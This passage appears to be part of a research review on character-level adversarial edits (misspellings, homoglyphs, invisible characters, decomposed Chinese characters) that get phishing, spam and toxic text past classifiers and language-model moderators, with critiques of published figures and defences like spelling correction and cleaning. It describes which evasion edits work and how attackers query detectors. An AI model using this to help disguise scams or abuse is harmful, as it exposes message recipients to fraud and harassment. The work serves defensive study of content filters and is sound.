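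The researchers then changed up to 10% of the text in each phishing email by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting characters. The table shows the accuracy they report.

| Network | Unedited emails | Edited phishing | Edited phishing, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharCNN | 93.7% | 91.3% | 95.2% |
| CharGRU | 97.7% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| CharBiLSTM | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.1% |

The CharCNN figures contradict others in the same paper. Besides accuracy, Chiper and Ionescu report weighted recall, which averages the recall of the two classes in proportion to their size. If the classes contain n₁ and n₂ emails, N in total, and the detector labels c₁ and c₂ of them correctly, weighted recall is:

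(n₁ ÷ N) × (c₁ ÷ n₁) + (n₂ ÷ N) × (c₂ ÷ n₂) = (c₁ + c₂) ÷ N

Weighted recall must equal accuracy, but for CharCNN on unedited emails the paper reports an accuracy of 93.7% and a weighted recall of 75.8%. CharCNN's weighted F1 also rises under attack, from 74.0% to 75.6%, while its accuracy falls. CharGRU's figures are more reliable, because its accuracy and weighted recall agree on unedited emails and differ by only 0.4 points under attack, at 96.0% and 95.6%.

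CharGRU's accuracy also understates the loss, because it includes unedited legitimate emails. If 47% of the test emails were phishing, as in the whole collection, a 1.7-point fall in accuracy means recall on phishing fell by about 3.5 points. Weighted recall suggests a fall of about 4.5 points. Either way, only about one in twenty of the phishing emails that CharGRU had caught escaped detection after the attack.

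### Why CharGRU lost so little

Reading characters probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepWordBug, the attack Chiper and Ionescu say they used, had halved a character-level network's accuracy on Amazon reviews.

The placement of the edits is a more likely reason. Chiper and Ionescu specify how many characters to change but don't mention DeepWordBug's ranking step, so they may have spread the edits over the text. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying intact, so a 250-word email would still contain well over a hundred intact words.

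The size of the drop is also consistent with random placement. Thirty random misspellings per Amazon review lowered the accuracy of Gao and colleagues' LSTM by 1.6 points, almost the same drop as CharGRU's.

CharGRU could also rely on features that scattered typos leave mostly intact. Chiper and Ionescu mapped which characters influenced their networks' decisions and found that links, HTML tags and capitalised phrases mattered in phishing emails. Relying on these features also caused a false alarm on a legitimate email containing program code full of symbols and capital letters.

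### Mostly spam, and mostly old

About 87% of the emails labelled phishing come from general spam collections. Only 6,397, or 6%, come from archives devoted to phishing or financial fraud, and the remaining 7% come from a mixed phishing dataset. One email that the paper presents as correctly detected phishing advertises a work-from-home scheme. Edits can affect advertising and fraud differently, as the SpamDam results for text messages suggested, so CharGRU's figures apply more to spam than to phishing.

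The training, validation and test subsets total 232,769 emails, about 4,800 more than the collection contained before the researchers removed duplicates. The researchers don't explain the difference. If some emails are in both the training and test subsets, the detectors would look better than they are.

Adversarial training raised CharGRU's accuracy on edited emails to 98.6%, higher than its original accuracy on unedited ones. Chiper and Ionescu added edited copies of 40% of the phishing emails to the training data, but no edited legitimate emails. Like the retrained BERT for text messages, CharGRU could therefore have learned to treat garbled words as a sign of phishing, and the test couldn't reveal this because it contained no edited legitimate emails. The paper doesn't report how the retrained network performed on unedited emails, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

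The same retrained network reached only 94.9% in a separate test on 1,000 edited emails. A random sample of that size should rarely differ from the full result by more than one percentage point, so the sample or the edits probably differed from those in the full test.

### Attacks that query the detector

Attacks that test their edits on the detector cause far more errors. In an early example summarised by Chiper and Ionescu, Gholampour and Verma (2023) ran four attacks on phishing detectors built from BERT and related models, and error rates exceeded 70% in some cases. Three of the four attacks replace whole words, so that figure doesn't show how well character edits worked.

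Kulal and colleagues tested only character edits. Their phishing emails come from two phishing archives, Millersmiles and Nazario, and their legitimate emails come from the energy company Enron. They attacked 498 phishing emails with three attacks: DeepWordBug, Pruthi and colleagues' attack, and a version of TextBugger without word replacement.

The five classifiers are logistic regression, an SVM, Random Forest, k-nearest neighbours (KNN) and a simple neural network. KNN gives an email the label of the most similar training emails. Each classifier takes the average of an email's word vectors as input.

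The researchers trained each classifier twice, once after ordinary text cleaning and once after cleaning that also corrected spelling and split run-together words. The table gives the attack success rate for each version in that order.

| Classifier | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Pruthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97% / 97% | 73% / 94% | 8% / 6% |
| SVM | 97% / 94% | 81% / 74% | 17% / 8% |
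| Neural network | 69% / 95% | 60% / 94% | 6% / 12% |
| Random Forest | 60% / 57% | 67% / 83% | unreliable |
| KNN | 21% / 38% | 26% / 54% | 15% / 31% |

The Random Forest results for the attack by Pruthi and colleagues are identical to those for DeepWordBug, including the number of queries, so they are probably a copying error.

The attack by Pruthi and colleagues, so effective against BERT on film reviews, usually failed here, although it made about 1,400 queries per email, compared with roughly 70 to 140 for DeepWordBug. It changed only about two words in a successful attack, and averaging makes each word less important. If an email has n words with average vector m, and a misspelling removes a word with vector v, the new average is:

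m + (m − v) ÷ (n − 1)

The mean length after ordinary cleaning is 31 words. At that length, losing one word moves the average vector by a thirtieth of the distance between m and v. DeepWordBug changed more words, about nine per successful attack on logistic regression, so it could move the average vector much further.

The attack's low success rates against KNN may partly reflect a lack of feedback. KNN classifies each email by its three nearest neighbours. If all three are phishing emails, deleting one word will often leave the confidence at 100%, so the attacker can't tell which words matter. An attacker could avoid this problem by preparing the edits on another classifier.

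### Spelling correction as a defence

Before spelling correction, ordinary cleaning deletes digits and special characters. If a digit replaced the "i" in "film", cleaning would leave "flm", which a spelling corrector can turn back into "film". The corrector may make up to two character changes per word. A second program splits run-together words, so "plotsummary" becomes "plot summary".

Kulal and colleagues saved the emails that had fooled each classifier, cleaned them again and resubmitted them. Of the DeepWordBug emails that had fooled it, the neural network caught 18% with ordinary cleaning and 89% with correction. For TextBugger, the figures were 42% and 63%.

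Those percentages cover only successful attacks, and the attacks succeeded more often against the neural network trained on corrected text. The next table therefore gives estimated recall over all 498 emails, assuming that each classifier still catches any email where the attack failed. The first figure in each pair is for ordinary cleaning and the second is for cleaning with correction.

| Classifier | Unedited | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
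|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88% / 89% | 16% / 84% | 47% / 52% |
| Neural network | 92% / 87% | 40% / 78% | 60% / 57% |
| Random Forest | 84% / 63% | 41% / 59% | 46% / 52% |
| KNN | 84% / 47% | 69% / 40% | 66% / 32% |

The table omits the SVM because the paper gives its recall on the same unedited emails as anything from 82% to 92%.

Against DeepWordBug, correction worked very well for logistic regression and fairly well for the neural network. Against TextBugger, it helped two classifiers slightly but did not help the neural network. KNN did worse with correction in every condition, including on unedited emails. Kulal and colleagues conclude that correction substantially improves robustness, but they compare only the emails that had already escaped detection, which hides these losses.

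In successful attacks on the neural network, TextBugger altered more than half the words and DeepWordBug about a fifth, so TextBugger left the corrector less intact text to work with. If the adapted version of TextBugger still inserted spaces, neither step would rejoin the split words.

The researchers also tested their own attack, which included homoglyphs. It succeeded 88% of the time against the neural network trained on corrected text, and correction recovered 89% of the emails that had evaded detection. That recovery rate is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report results for homoglyphs separately from the other edits.

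A more serious limitation is that the attack programs edited text until the classifier misclassified it, and the researchers applied the corrector only afterwards. An attacker who could query the classifier and corrector together would keep only the edits that survived correction. Recall would probably be lower against that attacker than the reported figures with correction.

The programs also seem to have edited emails that the researchers had already cleaned. The published examples lack ordinary function words, and the average length varies from 31 to 43 words depending on the cleaning method. A scammer has to edit the original email, with its links and full sentences. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) criticise a similar practice in research on phishing websites, where attacks often alter the numbers a detector extracts from a page instead of the page itself. They call such evaluations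 "of questionable value" for judging the real threat.

### What correction does to ordinary mail

Kulal and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 4,491 newer phishing emails and 22,458 legitimate ones, all unedited. Correction raised the neural network's recall from 90.1% to 93.1% but lowered its precision from 83.4% to 77.2%. Those figures imply that it misclassified roughly 800 legitimate emails (about 3.6%) without correction and 1,240 (5.5%) with it. Of the five classifiers that used these word vectors, only the SVM had a higher F1 score with correction.

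A corrector can turn a name or technical term into a common word, which may explain some of the false alarms. It can also remove a misspelling that would have helped the classifier recognise a scam.

With ordinary cleaning and no attack, the neural network caught 98.8% of phishing emails from the same period as its training data but only 90.1% of newer ones. That drop is about twice as large as the one scattered edits caused for CharGRU.

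The legitimate emails all came from Enron and dated from 1997 to 2002, whereas the phishing emails in the Millersmiles archive dated from 2005 to 2024. A classifier could tell many of them apart by recognising Enron's business vocabulary, so the false-positive rates are weak evidence of how often these classifiers would block a customer's email today.

### When edits make a spam filter stricter

Hotoğlu's thesis seems at first to show that targeted misspellings defeat spam filters. She trained six neural networks on collections of spam and legitimate email and edited the words that mattered most. In one method of choosing these words, called spam weights, she submitted each word on its own to an LSTM and recorded the resulting spam probability. She then altered the words with the highest probabilities in spam and those with the lowest in legitimate emails.

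Inserting letters this way lowered the LSTM's accuracy on the Enron spam collection from 98.6% to 64.4%. The thesis attributes the drop to the filter accepting spam as legitimate, but its own figures show the opposite.

The 2,395 "false positives" in the thesis must be legitimate emails that the filter flagged as spam. They belong to a class of 3,247 emails. In another collection, SpamAssassin, the corresponding class has 1,394 emails and the other has 477. These sizes nearly match the SpamAssassin test set in the later paper based on the thesis, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), which has 1,391 legitimate emails and 480 spam emails. The recall column confirms this interpretation, because it matches the share of spam emails that the filter labelled correctly.

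Read this way, the results for inserted letters on the Enron collection are:

| Filter | Spam caught, unedited | Spam caught, edited | Legitimate flagged, unedited | Legitimate flagged, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.3% | 99.9% | 1.2% | 73.8% |
| Fully connected network | 98.0% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 42.8% |
| CNN | 99.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% | 47.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.2% | 99.9% | 1.0% | 41.7% |
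| Transformer | 96.9% | 98.1% | 2.5% | 28.2% |

DistilBERT, the sixth filter, also caught 98% of edited spam and flagged 73% of edited legitimate emails as spam. The thesis gives two different baselines for DistilBERT, so the change in its spam recall is uncertain.

These filters apparently treat unknown words as a sign of spam. When Hotoğlu replaced the chosen words with the "unknown" token, the LSTM still caught 99.9% of spam but flagged 93% of legitimate emails. The filters could have learned this association from spam that already contained odd spellings and random strings. BERT-tiny may have learned something similar from text messages.

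The attack failed to get scams past the detector. The fall in accuracy wouldn't help a scammer, who doesn't edit other people's legitimate emails. But it does show how a filter that resists misspelt spam can harm a customer who types carelessly or uses unfamiliar names.

The attack worked slightly better when it chose words by a network's attention weights. With this method, inserting letters cut the share of spam emails caught (recall) from 98.0% to 90.7% for the fully connected network and from 98.3% to 96.1% for the LSTM.

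### Hidden characters in real mail

None of these email experiments tests invisible characters separately. Hotoğlu and Kulal and colleagues remove special characters before classification, which would probably delete many invisible ones. Chiper and Ionescu's networks recognise only 95 characters: English letters, digits and common symbols. Invisible characters and Cyrillic look-alikes fall outside that set, but the paper doesn't describe how the software handles them.

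The experiments also can't show how often scammers use hidden characters. Much of the data comes from spam collections from 2008 or earlier, and cleaning can remove hidden characters. A reliable count would need the original messages, including their HTML. Because HTML formatting can also hide ordinary letters, searching only for unusual Unicode characters would miss some hidden text.

Such a count would need legitimate emails for comparison. Some emoji contain an invisible joining character, several writing systems use similar characters to control how letters connect, and newsletters use them to adjust the inbox preview. Blocking every email with an invisible character would therefore cause false alarms. A cleaning rule could instead ignore these characters when classifying the text and still deliver the original message.

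### Misspellings and the recipient

Kulal and colleagues write that poor grammar and spelling once made phishing easy to recognise, but they present this as background and don't test whether misspellings make recipients suspicious. The reader studies of film reviews and toxic comments don't settle this either. They tested whether people understood a text or noticed the changes, and someone may understand a misspelt bank notice but not trust it.

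The number of edits suggests that misspellings could limit how well these attacks work on recipients. Against the neural network with ordinary cleaning, DeepWordBug succeeded 69% of the time and altered about eight of the 31 words in an average cleaned email. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues altered about two words and succeeded 6% of the time. If misspellings do put recipients off, DeepWordBug would fool the filter more often but put off a larger share of the people who received its emails.

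A scammer can also avoid misspellings. Kulal and colleagues had ChatGPT and Llama write phishing emails, which were grammatical and correctly spelt. The neural network caught 98% of them with ordinary cleaning and all of them with correction, so good spelling didn't help them evade this filter. The test was small, however, because the researchers generated about 300 emails and kept only the 88 they judged realistic enough.

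## Language models as the detector

A spelling corrector replaces misspelled words with the likely intended ones before a separate classifier labels the text. A large language model might do both jobs at once. Developers train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. They can then use it as a detector by prompting it, which means describing the task and asking for a label, or by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples.

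### Why a broken word may still be readable

The training text of a large language model presumably contains many misspellings in contexts that make their meaning clear. The model can also use the surrounding words, so it may recognise "draedful" as "dreadful" in a complaint about a film. But its tokeniser still splits the misspelt word into fragments, much as BERT's does.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, used school mathematics problems to measure how much this fragmentation matters. They first made every character a separate token without changing the text. Losing whole-word tokens did little harm to the large models. The share of problems solved fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and from 93.6% to 88.3% for the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested, from 2024. The smallest Qwen3 model fell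 from 58.9% to 24.0%.

Extra characters did much more damage. When the researchers inserted one invisible character after every visible one, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three, it fell to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one invisible character and 70.6% with three. Inserting a visible letter instead of an invisible character cut the Qwen3 model's accuracy to 3.2%, because the tokeniser merged the added letters with their neighbours, which hid the original ones. This extra damage disappeared when the researchers kept all characters separate.

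With its step-by-step reasoning mode off, the Qwen3 model solved 43.4% of the problems containing one invisible character per visible one. It solved 66.0% when told to remove the noise first, and 78.8% when the prompt also included a worked example. It wrote out the restored text in whole words, which suggests that it recognised the words instead of deleting the extra characters one by one.

These percentages don't predict how well a content filter would work. The noise is far heavier than in most attacks on detectors, and one misread number can make a mathematics answer wrong, whereas a filter can misread several words and still choose the right label. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also notes that existing tests give limited evidence on whether an edit has the same effects on models of other sizes and families.

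### Chinese posts and twelve recent models

For content moderation, the best evidence on recent models comes from *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested twelve language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 980 items from three Chinese collections of harmful and harmless text.

Many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 and 口. One type of edit, decomposition, writes the parts side by side, like typing "vv" for "w". The other, cross-script substitution, replaces parts with homoglyphs, such as similar-looking Japanese letters. People could still read the results. Two annotators identified 99.1% of the altered characters without any context.

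Each model labelled the original and edited versions of a post as hostile to a group, otherwise abusive, benign, or too unclear to judge. Across 176,916 pairs, the models kept 75.7% of the labels they had got right on the original posts. The share of harmful posts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts they wrongly labelled harmful rose by 4.7 points.

The 24.3% of correct labels lost includes harmless posts that the models began to flag, and posts whose label changed from "hostile" to "abusive", which a moderator would probably remove either way. It therefore doesn't measure the share of harmful posts that would escape a filter. The models also corrected some of their earlier mistakes. The results for each label imply that overall accuracy fell from about 50% to 45%, so the models lost the correct label on about 12% of all posts and gained it on about 7%.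 The attack may not have caused all of these changes, since a language model can give different answers to the same text.

The next table shows how many of its originally correct labels each model kept when the edits covered the whole post. The tests used a balanced subset of 157 posts and a prompt that didn't mention disguised text.

| Model | Decomposition | Cross-script | Cross-script, as an image |
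|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88% | 77% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 67% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 63% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% | 76% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82% | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68% | 69% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 60% |
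| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% | 73% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% | 53% |

Each figure comes from only about 100 posts, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the range is too wide to be chance. Model size doesn't explain the range, since Intern-S1-Pro, with a published size of a trillion parameters, did much worse than Intern-S2 Preview, which has 35 billion.

The image results support the idea that the tokeniser causes part of the problem. For the ten models that accept images, showing the post as a picture raised the average for cross-script edits from 67% to 74%. A picture preserves the resemblance that makes these edits readable to people, while text input contains only the foreign letters' codes. But pictures lowered the average for decomposition from 76% to 70%, so switching to images wouldn't be a general defence.

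Wang and colleagues also found that editing the words that determine the label was only slightly more disruptive than editing the rest of the post. Across the full set of tests, the models kept 77.3% of their correct labels when only the label-determining words changed and 81.6% when only the other words did. Editing both reduced this to 68.3% and raised the share of missed harmful posts by 12.5 percentage points.

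Across all three placements, warning the models that the text might be disguised raised the average for cross-script edits only slightly, from 76.2% to 77.6%. GPT-5.5 improved more, from 67% to 77% on fully edited posts.

The warning didn't solve the problem, partly because the models still had to choose a label after transcribing the post and reconstructing the intended message. In about a third of the edited cases, the transcription and reconstruction were both close enough to the reference versions, but the label was wrong. Many of those labels would probably have been wrong without the edits, since the models mislabelled about half of the unedited inputs. Moderation labels are also hard for people. The agreement score between two annotators was 0.33, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

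### Comments that had already fooled a detector

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) show that a language model can also help a smaller classifier detect toxic English comments. They built a dataset, DynEscape, with nine types of change, each applied separately. Six alter the characters of a word by inserting symbols, repeating letters, swapping letters, removing letters, substituting look-alikes or masking letters with symbols. Another type replaces phrases with abbreviations, and another adds unrelated harmless words before the comment.

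To build DynEscape, the researchers collected about 5,600 words associated with toxicity, then altered 20% of the words in each text. They tested the altered texts on detectors such as Llama 3 and kept only those that got past. Because DynEscape contains only successful attacks, a detector's error rate on it doesn't measure how often an ordinary attack succeeds. The selection probably makes every detector look weaker.

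They altered harmless comments in the same way, so that a detector couldn't learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse. The adversarial training of the text-message and email filters described earlier lacked this precaution, since it edited only the spam or phishing examples. But the paper doesn't explain what "getting past" a detector means for a harmless comment, and it reports accuracy without separating missed abuse from false alarms.

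GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, labelled 85.8% of the original comments correctly but only 69.5% of the edited ones. Perspective, an established toxicity service, did somewhat worse, averaging 64.7% on DynEscape. On NoisyHate, the test set of misspellings written by real users, GPT-4o mini scored 80.1%.

In ContiGuard, GPT-4o mini doesn't choose the label. It suggests what the altered comment may mean and which parts may be toxic. BERT converts the comment and these hints into two vectors, x and a, and the system combines them:

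f = (x + w × a) ÷ (1 + w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the two vectors differ. At w = 0.5, the comment contributes two-thirds of the result and the hints one-third. Since w can't exceed 1, the hints never count for more than the comment, which limits the harm from a bad guess.

The system then learns the nine types of edit one after another. When Kang and colleagues trained BERT on a single type, it often did no better than guessing on others. Training on a new type can also erase what a detector learned about an older one, so ContiGuard keeps a few examples of each earlier type and trains the new version to represent them as the old version did. It also trains the classifier to rely less on features that don't help distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

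The table shows average accuracy over four different orders of the edits.

| Method | After 1 type | After 5 types | After 9 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one type after another | 84.2% | 78.2% | 78.3% |
| BERT, trained on all the data together | 84.1% | 84.6% | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard without the hints | 83.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard | 87.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |

Removing the hints lowered the final accuracy by 4.5 points, more than removing any other part tested. Plain BERT trained on all the data together came within 0.6 points of ContiGuard, so a moderator who can store old examples and retrain may gain little from the more complicated method. ContiGuard's full version also needs a call to GPT-4o mini for every comment. A version that uses the hints only in training handles about 220 comments a second and still beat GPT-4o mini on NoisyHate.

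By the final test, ContiGuard had trained on all nine types of edit, whereas GPT-4o mini and Perspective had no such training. Its 17-point lead over GPT-4o mini therefore shows the value of training on known edits, but is little evidence of how it would handle a new type.

### Text messages: robust or merely strict?

Salman and Basta (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, tested older language models on the text-message dataset later used in the phone-app experiments, with much the same attacks. The models were GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2, Llama 2 in two sizes, Mixtral and the smaller Mistral, all from 2023 or 2024.

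They conclude that most but not all of the models withstood the edits, and that fine-tuning made them considerably more robust. By contrast, homoglyphs cut the recall of two small classifiers in the later study, to 41% for the BERT model that Salman and colleagues trained and to 68% for one of the public BERT models they tested.

However, the attack messages were all spam, so a model that flags nearly everything would also seem robust. The next table shows that some of the prompted models came close to this on unedited messages. Its last column gives precision, calculated with the earlier formula, for a phone on which 5% of messages are spam.

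| Prompted model | Spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Precision at 5% spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.7% | 0.2% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 84.6% | 0.8% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 92.0% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 97.4% | 36.6% | 12% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 98.4% | 52.6% | 9% |

Llama 2 caught almost all the spam but also flagged more than half of the legitimate messages, so high recall on edited spam would not show that it resists the attacks. GPT-4 rarely flagged legitimate messages, but it missed one in seven spam messages before any were edited.

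Changing the prompt could also hurt performance as much as an attack. Adding ten randomly chosen spam examples lowered GPT-4's recall from 85.7% to 74.9%, while ten examples chosen to address its past mistakes gave a recall of 92.9%. A robustness figure for a prompted model therefore applies to the combination of model and prompt tested.

Fine-tuning removed most of this uncertainty. Mixtral reached 98.6% accuracy, with both error rates below 2%. But the later study's adversarially trained BERT, a far smaller model, did about as well on unedited messages. A large model would need to handle unfamiliar edits much better than BERT to justify its cost, and the models in this comparison are too old to show whether current ones do.

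### Five damaged emails

The evidence on phishing emails is much thinner. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o (2024) was 95% accurate, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) was 94% accurate and Grok-3 (2025) was 88% accurate.

Only five emails contained unusual characters, which old email software had introduced by accident. Three models, each given three prompts, made 45 predictions about these emails, and 42 were right. That 93% is close to the models' accuracy on ordinary emails, but 45 predictions about five emails are far less informative than predictions about 45 different emails. Accidental characters also may not fall in the words that matter. Hasan and colleagues state that they couldn't tell from their sample how the models would handle deliberate character substitution.

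In a test of deliberate rewording, GPT-4o rewrote 189 phishing emails in polished business English. Of the rewritten emails, 4.2% got past GPT-4o, 12.7% got past Claude Sonnet 4 and none got past Grok-3. Grok-3's perfect score, like Llama 2's high recall on spam, is explained by a tendency to flag too many messages. In a separate test with 170 legitimate English emails, Grok-3 flagged 24.1%, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

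### Prepared edits and searched edits

In all these studies, the researchers prepared the edited texts in advance or reused texts that had fooled other detectors. An attacker who can query the model repeatedly has a better chance of fooling it. On film reviews, Llama 2-Chat withstood most of TextBugger's attacks but few of Charmer's more thorough ones.

The rumour experiments did use such searches, against fine-tuned versions of Gemma, an open model from 2024. The larger Gemma resisted DeepWordBug's misspellings better than BERT did but was weaker against word replacement.

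SinoGlyphBench tests much newer models, but with fixed edits rather than an attacker who tries one spelling after another until the label changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept more than 90% of its correct labels under these fixed edits. An attacker who kept trying would probably do better, but if a prompted model returned only a label, the attacker would learn less from each attempt than from the confidence scores that TextBugger and DeepWordBug use.

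## What the cases share and which task differences matter

All the attacks described so far make the classifier lose a word that pointed to the correct label, while a person can still read that word. A simple model of a detector helps predict which differences between tasks should make an attack stronger or weaker.

### A detector that adds up evidence

Suppose that a detector gives each word in a text a weight and adds the weights to a starting value, b:

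s = b + Σwᵢ

The detector flags the text as harmful if s is above 0. Editing word i removes its weight, wᵢ.

Suppose b is −1. A concentrated text has one word of weight 4, a diffuse text has ten words of weight 0.4, and all their other words have weight 0, so both texts score 3. Editing the heavy word lowers the concentrated text's score to −1, so it escapes detection after one edit. Each edit to the diffuse text removes only 0.4, so it needs eight edits to escape, which lower its score to −0.2.

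Now suppose the detector has learnt to treat misspellings as suspicious and adds 0.3 for each edit. An edit then helps the attacker only if the word's weight is larger than this penalty. The concentrated text still escapes, with a score of −0.7. But each edit to the diffuse text now lowers its score by only 0.1, so it still scores 2 after all ten edits and can't escape.

What the attacker can see also matters. An attacker who sees only labels can find the heavy word in the concentrated text, because deleting it changes the label. The same attacker can't tell which words matter in the diffuse text, because deleting any single word leaves the label unchanged. An attacker who sees s can find all ten.

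The model leaves out the effects that words have on one another in real classifiers, where context can help identify a misspelt word. It also leaves out the fragments of that word, which may keep some of its weight or add weight of their own. It includes no text cleaning, query limit or human reader. It can suggest which way a task difference should push the results, but not by how much.

### Concentrated evidence and one-sided goals

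According to the model, attacks should work best when a few words decide the label. Toxicity detectors fit this description because a single swear word could give a harmless sentence a high toxicity score on Perspective. Some spam filters also seem to depend on keywords. Salman and colleagues found that two phone apps, SMS Shield and VeroSMS, tended to flag casual messages containing words such as "offer" or "free" and to miss scams without such obvious signs.

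Phishing classifiers that average an email's word vectors are closer to the diffuse case. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues succeeded 6% of the time against one of them, whereas a single edit made BERT mislabel 49% of the film reviews it had labelled correctly. The classifiers also differ, so concentration may not explain the whole gap.

The Chinese moderation tests fit the prediction less well. Language models kept 77% of their correct labels when edits fell on the words that determined the label, and 82% when edits fell only on other words. These models may depend more on the whole sentence than the simple sum implies.

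An abuser or scammer also needs only one kind of error, a harmful text labelled harmless. In the model, a text with no evidence of harm scores −1 and passes, so removing evidence always helps this attacker. A review classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative texts has no such default label.

The rumour results support this prediction, because DeepWordBug succeeded far more often on rumours that BERT had caught than on threads in general. However, restricting the count to caught texts slightly lowered the average success rate on hyperpartisan news and fact-checking. In one set of email experiments, misspellings made spam filters flag more legitimate mail, but the filters still caught nearly all the spam. Those filters seem to have treated unknown words as evidence of spam, so misspelling a familiar word didn't make an email look harmless.

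### Text length

In the model, length matters only indirectly, if longer texts contain more evidence or the attacker can make only a few edits. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested texts of very different lengths in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They trained BERT on each of ten public datasets and ran the same attacks on all of them. The attacks had access only to BERT's labels, not its confidence.

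The table shows DeepWordBug's success rates at two settings, 5 and 25, which appear to limit how many words it can change. "Sensitive information" means confidential material in company emails.

| What the detector looks for | Average words | Success at setting 5 | Success at setting 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic tweets | 14 | 56% | 85% |
| Sensitive information (EDENCE) | 22 | 23% | 80% |
| Sensitive information (FAS) | 29 | 41% | 78% |
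| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 58 | 36% | 58% |
| Computer-generated product reviews | 67 | 42% | 69% |
| Unverified product reviews | 100 | 9% | 12% |
| Spam emails (SpamAssassin) | 309 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Spam emails (Enron) | 312 | 0% | 0% |
| Unreliable news | 499 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Satirical news | 647 | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The attack almost never worked on texts averaging 300 words or more. This is partly because it could edit at most 25 words, which is more than an average tweet contains but only 8% of an average spam email. The restricted access probably explains more. DeepWordBug normally ranks words by how much changing each one lowers the classifier's confidence, but here it had access only to labels. When the evidence is spread across the text and no single word decides the label, it has no basis for ranking the words.

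BERT's accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. It was about 99% on both spam collections and on computer-generated reviews, where the attack succeeded 69% of the time. The two product-review datasets also gave very different results. What the detector has to recognise can therefore matter as much as the kind of text.

Length mattered much less when the attacker could see confidence scores. Asthana and colleagues found DeepWordBug only five points less successful on long IMDB reviews than on short phrases, although their models read only part of an average review. A long text seems to help the detector mainly when the attacker can make only a few edits or sees only labels.

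### Evidence that the attacker can't edit

A scammer has to keep the payload working, so in the model a link adds a weight p that no edit can remove. If p is 1.5, the score can't fall below −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the detector catches the message however many words the scammer misspells. If p is 0.8, the score can fall to −0.2 and the message can escape detection.

The text-message experiments suggest that the payload alone often provides too little evidence to flag a message as spam. Visible edits left links and phone numbers intact, but inserting spaces still lowered the Mezo app's recall from 89.6% to 47.3%. Giving links a large weight could flag legitimate messages, because banks and delivery firms send links too. To measure the payload's effect, researchers would need to attack the same messages with and without it.

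Evidence outside the text has the same role in the formula. The sender's record, other people's replies to a rumour or the destination of a link can add weight that misspellings don't remove. But if a scam comes from a hijacked account with a good record, that record might lower the score and help the attacker.

The experiments provide little evidence about the size of either effect. The phone-app tests excluded the sender's history, and the rumour and cyberbullying tests let the attack edit other people's posts.

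### Noisy text and the cost of false alarms

If ordinary messages contain many misspellings, a detector can learn some of them during training, so an edited word still has some influence on its prediction. This may be why inserted letters barely affected the BERT model that Salman and colleagues trained on text messages. But training on noisy text doesn't guarantee protection. ANTHRO's human-written misspellings usually fooled BERT and RoBERTa, although both had been trained on user comments.

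Noise also makes deliberate edits harder to recognise. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* points out that character limits already lead people to space text messages irregularly, so an attacker's changes to spacing blend in.

A detector that penalises misspellings will also penalise harmless typos. With a penalty of 0.3, it flags a harmless message with no suspicious words and four typos, which scores −1 + 4 × 0.3 = 0.2. With a penalty of 0.2, that message passes, and the diffuse text is still flagged because its score never falls below 1. But a harmless message with six typos is flagged too. Flagging the concentrated text after its one edit would require a penalty above 1, and the detector would then flag a harmless message for a single typo.

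The email filters that treated misspellings as suspicious had exactly this problem, and BERT-tiny may have it with text messages.

The acceptable penalty depends on the task. A false alarm may waste a moderator's time or stop someone from receiving a login code. Salman and colleagues argue that message filters should give false alarms much more weight than missed spam, because a false alarm hides a message the user expected. False alarms also make up a larger share of flagged messages when spam is rare.

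### The channel and the software

Some edits never reach the detector. In the phone tests, the sending app corrupted the characters that reverse text, but messages with homoglyphs and invisible characters displayed correctly. Unusual characters can also make an SMS more expensive.

Text cleaning can undo an edit that survives delivery. In the model, this puts the word's weight back into the sum. Invisible characters never worked against the multilingual BERT spam filter, whose default cleaning deletes them, but they got most spam past one public RoBERTa model. Both models detect the same kind of content, so the difference comes from the software, not the task.

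### What the reader has to feel or believe

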